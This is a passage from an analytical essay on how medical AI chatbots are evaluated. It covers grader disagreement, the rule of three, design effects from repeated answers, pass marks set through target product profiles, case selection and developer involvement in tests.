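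A few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Missing information was a better clue:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

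The second row is surprising. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, in which rheumatologists rated advice about pregnancy, attributes its low to moderate agreement to subjective judgment and differing interpretations of guidelines. This is plausible for a specialist topic, but in HealthBench genuine ambiguity made no measurable difference to disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement there, so filling in missing facts would leave most of the disagreement in place.

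### What a test can do when experts differ

Patients leave facts out, as the Oxford participants did, and a test can't measure how a chatbot handles that if the test writers fill in the missing facts in every case. It may be better to leave some cases incomplete and tell the graders what a good reply should do about the gap. For example, if a parent doesn't mention a baby's age, the standard could require the chatbot to ask.

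Graders can also practise on shared examples before they start. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, 13 of the 15 clinicians found a meeting with worked examples helpful. The researchers recommend choosing the relevant qualities in advance, which should prevent some arguments about which ones apply. For consequential decisions, they suggest using several independent raters. The testers can keep the separate ratings or have the group agree on one answer, depending on the purpose.

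A test that keeps the original ratings can report contested cases separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. A model that fails where all the doctors agree has a clearer problem than one that sides with a minority. Dropping the contested cases would be a mistake, because physicians disagree most about replies of middling quality, and the remaining cases would be too easy to judge. For some questions, a test should accept a range of answers. The doctors who tested ChatGPT Health accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of their vignettes.

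After these steps, testers still have to decide how many votes make a failure. In the example of the two doctors, the failure rate is 4% or 16% depending on that choice, so testers should make it before they see the results. One rejection might reasonably be enough to trigger a closer review of a reply that could kill someone.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a chatbot handles 60 emergencies and the graders agree that it made no mistakes. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is

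(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 60 cases, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 20 would pass all 60 about 4.6% of the time.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without any complications. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

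Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model causes harm in either 1% or 0.5% of cases. A run of 520 clean cases multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

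Choosing better cases can help more than adding cases. If an unsafe model would fail a hard case 90% of the time and a safe model would fail it 10% of the time, passing that case multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and testers rarely know how a safe model and an unsafe one would do on a case. A case that both would fail equally often doesn't help tell them apart, however difficult it is.

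### Why 600 answers can count as 87

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but many tests collect several answers to each scenario. Suppose there are m answers per scenario, each with variance σ², and any two answers to the same scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

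(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without the correlation, it would be just σ²/m. The second factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. A test with n answers in total therefore has an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Every answer to a scenario adds new information if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all the answers succeed or fail together, so those after the first add none.

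Each group in the Oxford study gave 600 answers to ten scenarios, or 60 per scenario. If ρ were 0.1, the effective sample size would be 600 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 600 / 6.9, or about 87. For a group that succeeds a third of the time, the margin of error would grow from about 4 percentage points to 10. The table shows the results for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Effective sample size of 600 answers to ten scenarios |
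|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 377 |
| 0.05 | 152 |
| 0.1 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 |

Adding participants would hardly help. With ρ at 0.1, even 6,000 answers to the same ten scenarios would count as only 99 independent answers. Spreading the original 600 answers over 100 scenarios, with six answers each, would make them count as 400. But the doctors would have to write 90 more scenarios, which may be why researchers often prefer to recruit more people.

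Correlations of this size are realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to language models 20 times each and measured a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when a model grades the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one set of items, and ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Running a model grader ten times therefore does little to make up for having only one grader.

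Repeating a question removes some of the randomness in a model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with pass-or-fail questions of evenly spread difficulty, where two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. By the same formula, the eight replies per case that OpenAI used for HealthBench Professional would cut the variance by 58%, close to the maximum.

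Clustering weakens the evidence most when testers want to generalise to new scenarios. ChatGPT Health missed none of the emergencies in 128 supplementary answers, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 2.3% if the answers were independent. But they covered only four emergencies. If the chatbot always handles a given emergency the same way, the answers amount to four observations, and a chatbot that misses half of all types of emergency would pass all four about 6% of the time. If its answers to the same emergency vary somewhat, the limit is harder to calculate. Putting an effective sample size of 87 into the rule gives 3.4%, but this is a rough guide because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures.

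Differences in scenario difficulty affect comparisons between groups less, because all the Oxford groups worked on the same ten scenarios. A hard scenario lowered everyone's results, so much of its effect cancels out. The study's comparison of chatbot users with the control group is therefore more precise than a sample of 87 would suggest, at least for those ten conditions. Less of the effect cancels out if chatbots help with some conditions and hurt with others, and it is hard to tell from only ten scenarios whether they do.

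### Setting the pass mark before choosing a model

None of the eight cases started from a required level of performance in a particular workplace. A target product profile, written before anyone builds or buys a product, sets that level by listing the minimum and ideal performance the product needs. *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from the development of drugs and diagnostic tests. Its profiles for health AI depend on the workflow around the tool, the capacity of the staff and services the tool relies on, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong results.

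Parsa and colleagues simulated a tool that screens heart tracings at Stanford for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that doctors often miss. Flagged patients go to a triage service and then to a specialist clinic, which both have limited weekly appointments. The researchers assumed that up to 5% of untreated patients die of the disease each year, compared with 0.5% of treated ones.

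With existing capacity, the tool reduced deaths only if its specificity was at least about 0.925, because less specific tools filled the appointments with healthy people. With 50% more capacity, a specificity of 0.85 was enough. A hospital could therefore make an inadequate tool useful by hiring staff.

A hypothetical health service shows how the calculation works. It has 1,000 chatbot users a day, of whom 50 have an emergency. Nurses call everyone the chatbot flags as an emergency and arrange care for those who need it. The nurses can make 150 calls a day. Without the chatbot, 40 of the 50 would get urgent care.

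The service is considering two chatbots. Chatbot A catches 98% of emergencies and has a specificity of 80%. Chatbot B catches 90% but has a specificity of 92%.

| | Emergencies flagged | False alarms | Emergencies reached with 150 calls | Emergencies reached with 250 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 49 | 190 | 31 | 49 |
| Chatbot B | 45 | 76 | 45 | 45 |

Chatbot A flags 239 people, so the nurses can call only 63% of them. If the nurses can't tell who is most urgent and the people they don't call stay at home, they reach about 31 emergencies, fewer than with no chatbot. Chatbot B flags 121 people, and the nurses reach all 45 emergencies among them.

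With 250 calls a day, A reaches four more emergencies than B but causes 114 more false alarms, or about 29 for each additional emergency. The service should choose A only if it considers one missed emergency worse than 29 unnecessary calls. Most people probably would, but they might not if those calls delayed other patients.

The service can turn this into a pass mark without looking at any product. If it has 150 calls and wants to reach at least 45 of the 50 emergencies, the chatbot must catch 90% of them. That leaves 105 calls for false alarms among the 950 other users, so the chatbot's specificity must be at least 89%. With 250 calls, a specificity of about 78% would be enough.

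To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot misses no more than 10% of emergencies, a test could use 29 independent emergencies and allow no misses. But a chatbot that misses only 5%, and so meets the service's needs, would have just a 23% chance of passing, so the service would probably reject it. The service would do better to use a few hundred emergencies and allow some misses.

A profile is less useful if its assumptions are wrong. For example, people may ignore the nurse, and clinicians may ignore the tool, as the Kenyan officers often did. Parsa and colleagues note that a profile can include estimates of how often users act on a result, but someone has to supply those estimates before the tool is in use. Sensitivity and specificity also suit a yes-or-no decision better than a discharge letter. For written work, the profile could instead set limits on the rate of dangerous errors and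 the time a reviewer needs. GDPval's time estimates imply a break-even win rate of about 28%, which is a simple pass mark of this kind.

### Case selection

Testers choose cases in such different ways that the scores can't be compared. HealthBench Professional favours difficult conversations, the test of ChatGPT Health included similar numbers of vignettes at most levels of urgency, and GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation. These choices make sense for finding weaknesses, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

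The Nigerian and Kenyan studies sampled patients who came to the clinics, so they can estimate how common errors are there. For the same reason, they included few cases of malaria in Nigeria and few treatment failures in Kenya. A hospital would learn more by testing on both an ordinary sample of its own patients and a separate set of rare emergencies, as long as it doesn't average the two scores.

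### The developer's role

OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and GDPval, and it funded the first Kenyan study and helped analyse it. Outside researchers ran the Mount Sinai and Oxford tests, which produced much less favourable results for its models. The difference may not be due to the developer's influence, because the outside tests were also harder. One focused on sorting patients by urgency, and the other scored what people decided after talking to the model.

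The two Kenyan studies allow a somewhat better comparison. PATH, rather than OpenAI, sponsored the later trial, and its physician panel also preferred the records from officers who had the tool, so the favourable ratings were not just a product of OpenAI's involvement. Some people from Penda took part in both studies, so the second was not a fully independent check.

Developers can also pay hundreds of physicians or draw on conversations from their own products, which outsiders can't easily do. But even when a company publishes its cases and rubrics, as OpenAI did with HealthBench Professional, outsiders can't see which cases it considered and left out.

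### The distance from expert judgment to outcome

McKinney and colleagues describe frameworks that rank evidence in stages. The lowest stage is a test on existing data. It is followed by silent deployment, in which a model runs on current patients' data without affecting their care, and then by a randomized comparison with routine care. Most of the eight cases belong to the lowest stage or, like the Oxford study, use volunteers instead of patients.

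The Oxford, Nigerian and Kenyan studies each found less favourable results when they measured closer to the patient.

Three cases don't establish a general rule, and the closer measures were sometimes too imprecise to detect a modest benefit. The Kenyan trial is still the most informative on this point, because its ratings and failure counts come from the same clinics, officers and tool. Neither the choice of cases nor the developer's role can explain why the ratings clearly improved and the failure counts didn't.
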